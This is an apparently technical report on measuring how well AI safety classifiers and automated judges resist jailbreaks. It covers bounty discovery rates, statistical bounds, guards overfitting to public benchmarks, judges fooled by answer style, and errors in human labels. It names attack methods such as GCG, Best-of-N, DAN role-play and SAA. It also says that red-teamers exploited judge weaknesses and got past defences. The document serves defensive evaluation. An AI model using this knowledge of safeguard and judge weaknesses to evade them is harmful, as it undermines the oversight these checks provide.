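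Anthropic estimates that red-teamers spent 4,720 hours attacking the prototype, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives. Nine reports answered more than six questions in that much detail. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which is far too much for a product.

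The second system used smaller classifiers and covered only chemical weapons. It blocked over 95% of 5,681 jailbreak attempts built with techniques that Anthropic had kept out of the classifiers' training data, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. On 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. This system is much more practical, but the evidence that it resists attack comes from automated tests, not from the thousands of hours of human red-teaming.

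Anthropic chose its thresholds to catch as many jailbreaks as possible within set limits on false alarms. If the jailbreaks it used to choose the thresholds included the held-out attacks, the 95% figure slightly overstates the classifier's performance.

The closest thing to a link between the two systems is a version of the improved classifiers that covered all four kinds of weapon. It refused about 1.74% of traffic and did better than the prototype on a sample of the old bounty queries. Those queries were aimed at the prototype, though, and according to the paper, the result may not be representative.

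*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes the production system that followed in January 2026. Its first stage passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second. Anthropic measured a refusal rate of 0.05% in a month-long shadow deployment, where the system scored live traffic without affecting users. The second stage therefore clears about 109 of every 110 exchanges it receives.

The paper compares this 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, but the earlier figure was an increase over the model's existing refusals, measured on a small sample with a different system. The paper's rebuilt version of the last generation refused only 0.073% of production traffic. By that fairer comparison, the improvement in refusals is rather small. The larger gain was in computation, which fell to 3.5% of the last generation's.

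### What a discovery rate measures

For the later bounty programmes, Anthropic counted high-risk vulnerabilities. An attack qualifies if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The high-risk vulnerability discovery rate is the number of such attacks per thousand red-team queries. The intervals below are calculated from the counts, assuming that discoveries happen at random at a constant rate.

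| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per thousand | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Single classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Production | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

Recall is the share of a fixed list of attacks that the classifier catches. A discovery rate measures how much searching it takes to find an attack that works. The discovery rate matters more for universal jailbreaks, because once one person has found a method, others can copy it. A classifier could block 99.99% of the queries in a bounty programme and still fail to stop a single published method.

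Live red-teaming also tests the whole system around the classifier. In the 2025 programme, one report looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic traced it to a bug that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Running stored prompts through the classifier alone would not have revealed the bug.

The counts are too small to rank the four systems confidently. If the last-generation and production systems were equally hard to break, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the production system about 15% of the time.

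The number of queries is also a poor measure of effort. For the two later systems, Anthropic stopped counting queries against a credit allowance, which may have led red-teamers to send more low-effort attempts and so lowered the rate. It also gave them sample questions with the grading criteria, which probably helped, and replaced four of the eight target questions.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The two rates must measure meaningfully comparable quantities, and each measurement must be valid. The first condition is hard to meet when discovery rates come from programmes with different questions, rewards and guarded models. The second depends partly on the automated judge that grades the answers, and many of the best-scoring reports in 2025 exploited weaknesses in the judge instead of the classifier.

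### How much does a clean result prove?

Suppose a classifier catches all *n* attacks in a test. If its true miss rate is *p* and the attacks are independent, the probability of a clean result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper 95% confidence limit is the miss rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

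*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a classifier catches all 100 attacks in a test, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is about 3%, because any higher rate would have produced at least one miss more than 95% of the time. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 attacks without a miss. Conformal risk control needed only 99 examples for a 1% target because its guarantee holds on average over many possible samples.

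The same arithmetic applies to people. None of the 183 active participants in the 2025 programme found a universal jailbreak. If each counts as one independent try, the chance that a similar person would succeed with similar time and rewards is below about 1.6%. A thousand such people could still include about 16 who succeed. The participants were testing the prototype that refused 44% of traffic.

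The formula fails badly when the attacks aren't independent. The SAA family in *Beyond AUROC* has 500 prompts, but they are all variants of a single request, so the test is closer to one attack than to 500. On Llama-2, MTK caught 11.4% of the prompts at a false-alarm rate of 5.4%. Loosening the threshold until the false-alarm rate reached 7.6% raised recall to 100%, because the prompts had nearly identical scores. A tester using the looser threshold would have seen no misses in 500 prompts and calculated an upper limit of 0.6% on the miss rate.

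Survey statisticians correct for this with a design effect. If each original attack has *m* variants and the results for variants of the same attack have a correlation of ρ, then

effective *n* = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here is what happens to a clean result on 500 attacks that consist of 25 originals with 20 variants each.

| Correlation between variants | Effective *n* | Upper limit on miss rate |
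|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0.6% |
| 0.2 | 104 | 2.9% |
| 0.5 | 48 | 6.3% |
| 1 | 25 | 12% |

If the classifier misses nothing, we can't estimate the correlation ρ from the outcomes, because we can't see whether misses cluster. The cautious choice is to assume that ρ is 1 and count only the originals.

It isn't always obvious what counts as an original. *Beyond AUROC* also applied the SAA method to 850 different harmful requests, and MTK's recall on Llama-2 was 11.2%, almost the same as on the single request. Without the text that SAA adds, recall on those 850 requests was 93.5%. Varying the request added almost no information about the method.

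Results can also depend on the request. In Anthropic's 2025 programme, the hardest target question was answered in four reports and the easiest in more than 30. The 5,681 held-out attempts covered only ten questions, so they are clustered by question as well as by technique. The paper's error bars are calculated as if every attempt were independent, which gives a margin of about 0.6 percentage points either side of 95%. Because of the clustering, the real margin must be wider, perhaps much wider.

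### Overfitting to public suites

Developers can download the public suites and train a guard on them directly, or keep adjusting it until it does well on them. A high score is then no longer good evidence about new attacks. One *Beyond AUROC* experiment replaced some of MTK's reference examples with ones built like SAA. MTK's recall on SAA with Llama-3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, but its average recall on the other 11 families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%, a drop that a test using only SAA prompts would have missed.

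*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, 85.3%, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) reports top results on 8 of 14 public English benchmarks.

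Accuracy is a bad measure for this comparison. About 500 of the public prompts are harmless, while 135 of the 145 new ones are harmful, so a guard that lets nearly everything through will do worse on the new prompts even if it has memorised nothing. Recall on the harmful prompts can be roughly estimated from Young's totals. Qwen3Guard's recall was about 90% on the public prompts and between 29% and 36% on the new ones, so its drop is real. Llama Guard 3 8B's recall was about 21% to 22% on the public prompts and 19% to 27% on the new ones, so its reported 26-point gap in accuracy comes almost entirely from the different mix of prompts.

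Young suspects some guards had trained on the public prompts, but says the results can't prove it. The new prompts put harmful requests in plausible professional settings and avoid openly harmful words, so they may just be harder. Young also wrote them for the study, in styles expected to succeed. There are only 145 of them, so the margin of error is about 8 percentage points.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) avoided the problem of difficulty by testing on the same public datasets in different ways. Fomin, of the security company Zenity, trained detectors on the internal activity of language models, using 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text. The measure was the AUC, the probability that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one. With Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 when the training and test items came from the same datasets. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin held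 out each dataset in turn, training on the others and testing on the one held out.

Results on individual unseen datasets varied far more than this suggests. Recall was 99% on one set of attacks and 43% on another. The false-alarm rate was 0.4% on Dolly's instructions but 17% on a collection of office emails, so the harmless test data has to be held out from training too.

The gap may exist partly because most of the datasets were either entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so a detector could label an item correctly by recognising its source. A separate classifier identified the source 96.6% of the time. But removing 14 features that looked like shortcuts hardly changed the results, and Fomin doesn't claim that they caused the gap. Seven standard methods for making detectors generalise failed to close it.

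Testers can address this by holding out whole attack families from both training and the choice of threshold. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes an evaluation that does much of this. It removes duplicates across datasets, fixes one threshold at a low false-alarm rate, and checks whether that threshold still works on a dataset left out of training. For one test in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic separated its data by author, using about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was never used in training.

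An operator who buys a guard usually can't find out what it was trained on, so only private, newly written attacks can reliably test how it handles attacks it wasn't trained on. Even these lose their value once the vendor has seen them and adjusted the guard.

### What suites leave out

The main criticism of fixed suites is that attackers adapt. Fomin cites Nasr and colleagues (2025), who got past 12 recent defences by tailoring their attacks to each one and argued that fixed tests overstate how robust defences are. Suites also tend to leave out long conversations and languages other than English, as Young's did. Anthropic's 2025 bounty programme covered only a chatbot with preset questions, so we can learn little from it about agents.

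Fomin replies that the two kinds of test find different faults and that a developer needs both. *Beyond AUROC* deliberately assumes an attacker who only copies published prompts, because a detector that misses those is inadequate even against attackers who don't adapt to it. This is a good reason to use suites to reject bad classifiers, but it doesn't help much in judging a classifier that passes. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's two-stage system in 569,000 bounty queries, but expert red-teamers outside the programme did find some, using substantial effort and automated tools.

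## Can the automated judges that grade red-team results be trusted?

Red-team tests produce far more answers than people can read. When FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, compared four chatbots for its *AI Security Leaderboard*, the first stage required 240,000 answers (1,500 jailbreaks, 40 harmful requests and four models). An automated judge, usually another language model, therefore grades the answers. *Comparison requires valid measurement* distinguishes a judge's verdicts from the criterion they stand in for, such as an expert's ruling on whether an answer breaks a company's policy. Red-teamers want to measure the criterion, but they usually have only the judge's verdicts.

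### Circular labels

Developers often reuse a judge's verdicts as labels for testing a guard model. Every disagreement then counts as a guard error, even when the judge is wrong.

Suppose a judge labels 1,000 answers, half of them harmful. It misses 20% of the harmful answers and flags 4% of the harmless ones, so it labels 420 answers harmful and 580 harmless. A perfect guard would flag all 500 harmful answers. But measured against the judge's labels, its false-alarm rate would be 17%, because it would flag 100 of the 580 answers that the judge labeled harmless. A guard that copied all of the judge's mistakes would get a perfect result. If the developer raises the better guard's threshold to remove the apparent false alarms, the guard will start to miss harmful answers. The problem is hardest to notice when the guard and the judge come from the same language model or training data, because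 they probably make many of the same mistakes.

FAR.AI's grading is also partly circular. One part of its judge compares each answer with a rubric, a list of harmful details that an answer to the request might contain. FAR.AI built the rubrics from a jailbroken DeepSeek model's answers, after its own automated evaluator had discarded those that didn't comply enough. A harmful answer that takes a different approach from DeepSeek's may contain few of the listed details and so count as a failed attack.

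### Judges under attack

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the worst results for judges. The study used 100 harmful behaviours from the HarmBench benchmark and four open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 32B and two sizes of Google's Gemma 3). It sent some requests unaltered and combined others with attacks. These included GCG, an automated search for text that gets a model to comply, and Best-of-N, which generates many answers to the same request in the hope that one is harmful. People rated the harmfulness of answers from 1 to 5. The study converted these ratings to harmful or harmless and compared them with the verdicts of four judges, including HarmBench's own classifier and one called JailJudge.

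On average, the judges did little better than chance. On plain requests, HarmBench's classifier correctly graded 45% of the answers from Llama and 58% of those from the larger Gemma. Plain requests were among the hardest to grade for Llama but considerably easier for Gemma, so a judge's accuracy on an attack against one model can't be assumed to hold for another. Accuracy also varied between categories of harm and between behaviours.

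Moving the threshold wouldn't fix this. JailJudge's AUC on Llama's answers was between 0.48 and 0.64 depending on the attack, and 0.5 is chance. Adding more judges didn't help much either. On several behaviours, nearly all the judges agreed and were wrong. When all the other judges had misjudged an answer, the remaining judge's accuracy fell to as low as 17%. If the judges' mistakes were unrelated, that judge would have been about as accurate on those answers as on any others.

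However, people labelled only answers that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged. That filter removes most refusals, which are the easiest answers to grade. Suppose a judge grades all of 700 refusals correctly and 55% of 300 other answers correctly. Its accuracy is 86.5% on all 1,000 answers and 55% on the 300 that remain after filtering. The near-chance results are therefore compatible with the roughly 90% agreement that other studies report. They apply to answers that look like compliance, which an attack success rate mostly depends on, and don't show that judges are near chance on everything they grade.

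The filter also prevents the study from measuring an ordinary miss rate, because no human saw the harmful answers that StrongREJECT rated harmless. It weakens the finding that running an attack's search for longer didn't make the answers more harmful, too. The paper acknowledges that filtering out refusals probably made the early answers look more harmful.

The March 2026 text gives both 6,642 and 6,442 as the number of human labels and appears to swap the percentages of harmful and harmless answers. The abstract on the ICML conference page still gives 6,642. The difference of 200 labels hardly matters, but the apparent swap does, because accuracy depends on the mix of harmful and harmless answers. The AUC figures don't depend on that mix, so they are safer to rely on.

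As a partial remedy, the paper proposes a smaller benchmark of the 41 behaviours that judges grade most reliably. This raises their average accuracy to 70%, which is still low. Choosing behaviours that are easy to grade could also leave out the subtler harms that an operator most needs to test.

### Why repeated sampling collects false alarms

Many evaluations count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of the answers it produced. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer and the judge has a false-alarm rate of 1%. With one answer per request, the attack success rate is 1%. With 100 answers per request, the chance that the judge flags at least one is

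1 − 0.99^100 = 63%

This assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent. In practice, the judge will often give similar answers the same verdict, so the rate will rise more slowly. But an attack that samples more answers still has more chances to trigger a false alarm.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* examines how the choice of answer affects an attack's measured success rate. A tester who collects 100 answers can have a separate model pick the most promising one for the judge to grade, or can have the judge grade all 100 and count the attack as a success if it flags any of them. The second method can only raise the success rate, because one mistaken flag is enough. Even with a perfect judge, a success rate from 100 tries isn't comparable with a success rate from one.

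To correct for false alarms, people check a sample of the successes that the judge reported and calculate its precision. Then

corrected attack success rate = reported rate × precision

Here are two invented attacks on the same model.

| Attack | Reported rate | Precision | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples many answers | 60% | 30% | 18% |
| Takes one answer | 35% | 80% | 28% |

The correction reverses the ranking. The same thing happened in one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, where Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate and the lowest corrected one. Some of the reported progress in attacks and defences may therefore come from the judge's errors.

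Multiplying by precision removes false alarms but doesn't add back the harmful answers that the judge missed, so the corrected rate can be too low. The precision also has to be measured in the same unit the tester is counting, whether answers or requests. If 30% of flagged answers are harmful and the judge's mistakes are independent, a request with one flagged answer has a 30% chance of being a real success, while a request with five has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7^5). The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. This helps much less if the judge wrongly flags the same kind of answer every time.

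A judge's false alarms matter most for models that rarely comply. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, sent 400 harmful requests to each of 12 models, first plainly and then inside published jailbreaks. Three of the models had an attack success rate of 1.8% on the plain requests. A judge with a 1.8% false-alarm rate would produce the same rate for a model that refused every request.

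Pal used a type of judge that had a false-alarm rate of about 12% on the validation set of JailbreakBench, another benchmark. The judge's false-alarm rate on these three models' answers must have been below 2%, because false alarms can't outnumber flags. Most of those answers were presumably plain refusals. An operator who used the published 12% to correct the results would calculate a negative rate of harm.

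One person rechecked about 80 replies per model, and Pal measured agreement with the automated grades using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Kappa was 0.91 for Qwen2.5-72B, the largest Qwen model tested, and 0.71 for the smallest, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Across the 12 models, agreement fell almost steadily as attack success rose, probably in large part because small models gave many replies that neither clearly refused nor clearly complied. When Pal subtracted the share of such replies from each model's attack success rate, Phi-3.5-mini's rate fell from 25.4% to 16.2%, about level with a Llama model nearly 20 times its size. Large models still generally did better than small ones after this adjustment.

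### How answer style changes the miss rate

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, changed the style of answers but kept their content the same. They took 100 answers that people had already labelled, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. People then labelled the rewritten answers without seeing the original labels. The new labels matched the original ones at least 99% of the time, so any large change in a judge's verdicts came from the style.

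| Judge | Miss rate, original | Miss rate, list | Miss rate, news | Miss rate, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |

With 50 harmful answers, each is worth two percentage points, so WildGuard missed only five more stories than originals. The HarmBench classifier missed 12 more, which is hard to put down to chance. Llama Guard 3 missed no more stories than originals, but its false-alarm rate rose from 12% to 18%. Eiras and colleagues also found that text added to an answer to mislead the judge can have far larger effects.

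Style matters because attacks and models differ in the kind of answer they produce. A jailbreak that sets up a role-play tends to get a story, while one that imitates a technical document tends to get a list. Suppose both attacks really succeed half the time. With the HarmBench classifier's error rates in this experiment, the measured success rate would be 51% for the lists and 39% for the stories. A developer could also make a model appear safer by training it to write in a more literary style.

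*Judge Reliability Harness* describes software from RAND, a research institute, that automates this kind of test. The software edits answers without changing their meaning to check that the judge's score stays the same, then makes edits that do change the meaning to check that the score changes too. In preliminary tests of four judges on four benchmarks, no judge was reliable on all of them, and changes in formatting, wording or length could cause failures. A judge that passes such tests may still be consistently wrong.

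### What a pooled agreement figure hides

The *AI Security Leaderboard* gives unusually full details of how FAR.AI checked its judge. Three evaluators, all using GPT-5.4-mini, score each answer for compliance, relevance to the request and how much of the rubric it covers. An answer counts as a successful jailbreak only if it reaches all three thresholds. This reduces false alarms, but a single low score can make the judge miss a real jailbreak.

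Members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 jailbreak attempts by hand. Of these, 400 were on Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the judge had counted about half of them as successes and half as failures. The other 200 were a random sample of attempts on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which rarely gave harmful answers. The judge agreed with the final labels 89.0% of the time. The agreement column below is calculated from the published counts.

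| Type of harm | Attempts | Harmful answers | Agreement | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 80 | 60 | 75% | 33% | 0% |
| Chemical | 108 | 42 | 88% | 19% | 7.6% |
| Cyber | 136 | 44 | 96% | 11.4% | 0% |
| Explosives | 137 | 52 | 89% | 27% | 1.2% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 139 | 48 | 91% | 23% | 2.2% |
| All | 600 | 246 | 89% | 23.6% | 2.3% |

The judge missed a third of the real biology jailbreaks, which readers can't tell from the 89% agreement figure. Agreement is an average of recall on harmful answers and specificity on harmless ones, weighted by how many of each the sample contains. Three-quarters of the biology answers were harmful, compared with a third of the cyber answers. With the cyber sample's mix, the judge would have had 89% agreement on biology too, while still missing a third of the harmful answers. The judge was right on 99% of the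 200 attempts on Claude and GPT, none of which succeeded, and on 84% of the other 400.

Even the miss rates are probably lower than they would be in ordinary testing, because FAR.AI sampled about equal numbers of attempts that the judge had marked as successes and failures. Among the 400 attempts on Grok and Gemini, people found harmful answers in 28% of those the judge had not flagged. If the judge flagged only 20 of every 100 answers in another test, and 28% of the other 80 were harmful, it would catch at most 20 harmful answers and miss about 22, which is more than half.

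The leaderboard's main results depend on these errors. FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal in a field if it succeeds on at least 54 of 72 requests (75%). With a 33% miss rate, a biology jailbreak that worked every time would be scored as successful on only about 48 requests, and would have less than a one in ten chance of reaching 54. Random search found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in every field except biology. The judge's misses may be part of the reason, but they don't make a universal biology result impossible, since expert-designed attacks produced ten for the older Grok 4.3.

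FAR.AI acknowledges that its judge probably missed some jailbreaks, but argues that this doesn't affect comparisons between models because the error rates are similar. The miss rates for Grok and Gemini are close, at 23.0% and 24.7%. But the sample contained no successful jailbreaks of Claude or GPT, so there is no miss rate for either, and these are the two model families whose current versions had no universal jailbreaks in the results. The difference in miss rates would have to be enormous to explain the whole gap, since one set of expert-designed attacks found 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5. The evidence that Claude and GPT did much better is therefore strong, but the evidence that they had exactly zero universal jailbreaks is weaker.

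### What makes a judge usable

A tester needs the judge's error rates for each target model, kind of attack and category of harm. FAR.AI reported them by model and by category, but not by jailbreak technique, which *A Coin Flip for Safety* found to matter a lot. Covering all three at once takes many labels. Four models, five attacks and five categories make 100 combinations, so 60 harmful answers in each would take 6,000 labels. Even with 60 harmful answers in biology, the 95% interval for the miss rate ran from 23% to 46%.

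Human labels contain mistakes too, so disagreements need rechecking. FAR.AI's first labels disagreed with the judge on 84 of 600 attempts. Reviewers relabelled those 84 without seeing the earlier label or the judge's verdict, and sided with the judge on 18, which raised agreement from 86% to 89%. But they didn't recheck the 516 attempts where the label and verdict already matched, so the review could only raise agreement. If 3% of those matching labels were also wrong, correcting them would bring agreement back down to about 86%. Including a random sample of the matching attempts in the blind review would have revealed such errors.

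People also have to read both flagged and passed answers. Few teams can label every combination evenly, so it makes sense to label the answers that could change the conclusion. A team claiming that one attack beats another should check the flagged answers from both. If the claim is that a model has no universal biology jailbreak, the team should start with the attacks that came closest. If the judge counted 48 successes out of 72, reading the other 24 answers would show whether six more were harmful.

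## How reliable are human labels as ground truth?

Checking an automated judge against human labels only works if the labels are right. Human labellers also have miss rates and false-alarm rates, which depend on who the labellers are, what question they answer and why they are answering it.

### Crowd, expert and operator labels

Crowd labels come from people with no special training in the subject. Most labelling projects use three to five raters per item. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains ratings from 123 people in the United States, who all rated the same 350 conversations in which someone tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. They judged the chatbot's last reply for harm, bias, misinformation and other problems, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure".

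Expert labels come from people trained either in the subject or in an operator's policy, and these are quite different skills. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI know psychiatry, while the specialists who supplied the expert labels in DICES know content policy. Some papers use "expert" more loosely. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses "expert judges" for the people who settled disputed labels in its GuardZoo benchmark. They were professional annotators from a data company who had passed an exam on the benchmark's categories. This prepared them well to apply a written policy, but not to judge whether a recipe for a nerve agent would work.

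Operator labels are a by-product of other work. A moderator rules on a post to clear a queue, and a user approves an agent's command to get a task done, so neither is trying to produce ground truth. Operators like these labels because they cost nothing extra and come from real traffic.

Experts and crowds often answer different questions about the same item. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024) compares expert and crowd ratings of about 1,000 AI-generated images. Experts trained on specific safety policies marked each image safe, unsafe or unsure. A pool of 630 people, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, rated how harmful each image was to them and to others, from 0 to 4. For 25% of the images, most experts chose "safe" while the pool judged the image unsafe.

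Some of that gap arises because the study used the higher of each person's two harm scores, which pushes the public ratings up. The gap also varied by subject. The public objected to many stereotyped images that the experts passed, but often gave a zero to images that the experts considered violent. In the DICES conversations, the experts were stricter. An operator therefore can't apply a standard correction to turn crowd labels into expert ones.

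### Anchoring, fatigue and approvals

A labeller who sees the classifier's output first tends to agree with it, especially when unsure. This is called anchoring, and it makes the classifier seem more accurate than it is.

Suppose a classifier is right on 80% of items, a reviewer working alone is right on 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of items. If the reviewer instead sees the classifier's verdicts and accepts them automatically on half the items, agreement rises to 87%, although the classifier hasn't changed. Agreement with a reviewer who hasn't seen the verdicts understates the classifier's accuracy, but a tester who knows the reviewer's error rate can correct for that. When the reviewer has seen the verdicts, the tester would also need to know how often the reviewer deferred to them,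 which is much harder to find out.

Fatigue, a decline in accuracy over a long stretch of labelling, is a particular risk with rare harm because the work is so monotonous. In the first section's example, the classifier flags 10,890 messages, of which 900 are harmful. Reviewing them at 30 seconds each takes about 91 hours. A reviewer who stopped reading and marked everything harmless would still be right 92% of the time, and 99.99% of the time on a sample of unflagged messages, so overall accuracy is no use for detecting the problem.

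Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of their 123 raters for low-quality work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Those checks catch people who never paid attention, but they won't catch a careful moderator who gets sloppy in the last hour of a shift. A manager could measure that decline by mixing messages already known to be harmful into the queue and comparing the miss rate early and late in the shift.

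A user's approval is weak evidence that an agent's action was safe. The user may not have read or understood the command, or may have wanted the task finished. The harm may also fall on somebody else. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 1% are harmful, and users approve 97% of the harmless ones and 80% of the harmful ones. About 0.8% of the approved actions are then harmful, compared with 1% of all proposed actions.

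| | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 80 | 9,603 | 0.8% |
| Denied | 20 | 297 | 6.3% |

These figures are invented, but the pattern holds whenever people approve nearly everything. Approved actions are harmful 0.8% of the time, only slightly less than the 1% rate for all actions, while denied actions are harmful 6.3% of the time. If a developer used approvals as "safe" labels and a monitor flagged exactly the 100 harmful actions, 80 of those correct flags would count as false alarms. An approval does show that the user allowed the action, which matters if the monitor is meant to enforce the user's wishes.

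### How much agreement is good agreement?

The simplest measure of reliability is how often two people agree when they label the same items. When harm is rare, this rate is nearly always high. For example, if two raters each flag 20 of 1,000 items and have eight flagged items in common, they agree on 97.6% of all items but on only eight of the 32 that either of them flagged.

| | Rater B flags | Rater B passes | Total |
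|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A flags | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Rater A passes | 12 | 968 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

They agree on 976 items, or 97.6%. But if rater A is right, rater B missed 12 of the 20 harmful items.

Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement that two people would reach by chance if each kept flagging at the same rate. With observed agreement *p*ₒ and chance agreement *p*ₑ:

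κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here, the raters would both flag an item by chance 0.04% of the time (0.02 × 0.02) and both pass it 96.04% of the time (0.98 × 0.98), so *p*ₑ is 96.08%. Kappa is (0.976 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or 0.39. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Real labels also show that kappa can be lower where raters agree more often. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard system in which language models debate whether an answer breaks a policy. Three people labelled answers to nine kinds of prompt to test the system. On answers to DAN, a jailbreak that tells the model to play a character with no restrictions, all three agreed 92% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was only 0.53. On answers to GCG attacks, they agreed 80% of the time, yet kappa was 0.73.

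The 92% agreement mostly reflects obvious refusals, because hardly any of the DAN answers were harmful. The published figures imply that at least one of the three people called about 11 of the 100 answers harmful, and that all three agreed on only about three of those.

Kappa also has problems when nearly all items belong to one class. Two of the study's nine sets contained only harmless answers or only harmful ones, and the raters were unanimous on both. Chance agreement is then 100%, so kappa is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The paper lists both kappas as 1.000 and includes them in its average of 0.79. Without them, the average is 0.72. That is still decent, but the full table of counts would be a safer guide than either summary.

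OpenAI published only raw agreement for its clinicians, the 71% to 77% mentioned in the first section. These psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers to conversations involving psychosis or mania, suicide, or emotional reliance on ChatGPT, and judged whether each answer was desirable. Agreement of 74% would mean a kappa of 0.48 if each clinician rejected half of the answers, but only 0.19 if each rejected a fifth. The conversations were deliberately difficult, so clinicians would probably agree more often about ordinary ones.

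### Is disagreement noise?

One approach is to treat disagreement among labelers as error that a careful process should remove. The best argument for this is that a safety policy has to give one answer, since an operator either blocks a message or doesn't. A moderator's disagreement also adds no useful perspective if it comes from misreading the rules.

On this view, the clinicians' agreement gives a rough idea of their accuracy. If two clinicians are each right with probability *a*, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

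*a*² + (1 − *a*)²

Agreement of 71% to 77% then means that each clinician is right about 82% to 87% of the time. A perfect classifier tested against one clinician's labels would also score 82% to 87%, so a developer shouldn't expect a higher score. Taking the majority verdict of three clinicians would raise label accuracy to between 92% and 95%.

That calculation depends on there being a single right answer. Aroyo and colleagues argue that many safety questions don't have one, because people's backgrounds affect what they experience as harmful. A majority vote overrules the same people every time rather than cancelling out this kind of disagreement, so the researchers recommend keeping the whole distribution of ratings.

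Preserving the distribution of ratings takes many raters. Suppose 40% of the relevant population would call a reply unsafe. A panel of three will label it "unsafe" by majority 35% of the time, so the label depends heavily on who is on the panel. The 104 raters left in DICES after quality checks would put the share at 40%, give or take nine percentage points. An operator could then choose a rule, such as blocking any reply that more than 30% of people consider unsafe. A classifier could also learn to predict the share. A score of 0.4 would then be correct for this reply, but a test against majority labels would treat it as a low-confidence "safe".

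There is modest evidence of lasting differences between groups. Rastogi and colleagues found that Black raters from Generation Z agreed with one another 1.38 times as much as they agreed with everybody else, a pattern that disappears when all young raters are pooled. But a randomly chosen woman gave a higher harm score than a randomly chosen man only 55% of the time, where 50% means no difference. Between the youngest and oldest age groups, the figure was 50.3%. Reliability was low throughout, averaging 0.25, so most of the disagreement was between individuals rather than between these groups. Some of it may well be carelessness. Having people rate some items twice, a few weeks apart, would help show whether it is, because careless answers change more than opinions do.

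Whether disagreement between labellers is a sign of error depends on the question. A labeller who misjudges whether an answer contains working instructions for a bomb has made a factual mistake, but whether a joke is demeaning is much closer to a matter of opinion. In the image study, the experts and the public disagreed more about bias than about violence or sex. An operator still has to pick a rule for such cases, but it shouldn't treat everyone who would have picked a different rule as mistaken.

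### Why small label errors matter for rare harm

Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages are harmful, and labellers mislabel 2% of the harmful messages and 2% of the harmless ones. A perfect classifier would flag exactly the 100 harmful messages.

| | Labelled harmful | Labelled harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged | 98 | 2 | 100 |
| Harmless, not flagged | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 296 | 9,704 | 10,000 |

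The classifier caught 98 of the 296 messages labeled "harmful", so its measured recall is 33%. Its measured precision is 98%, because only two of the messages it flagged have the wrong label.

This is the base-rate problem from the first section again, with the labeller in the role of the classifier. A perfect classifier's measured recall is simply the precision of the "harmful" labels. At a label error rate of 2%, it falls quickly as harm gets rarer:

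| Prevalence | Measured recall of a perfect classifier |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 10% | 84% |
| 1% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 5% |

Labels that are good enough for a balanced benchmark can therefore be useless on a sample of real traffic. A developer who believed the 33% figure would lower the threshold to catch the "missed" messages. Those messages are all harmless, so the change would make the classifier worse.

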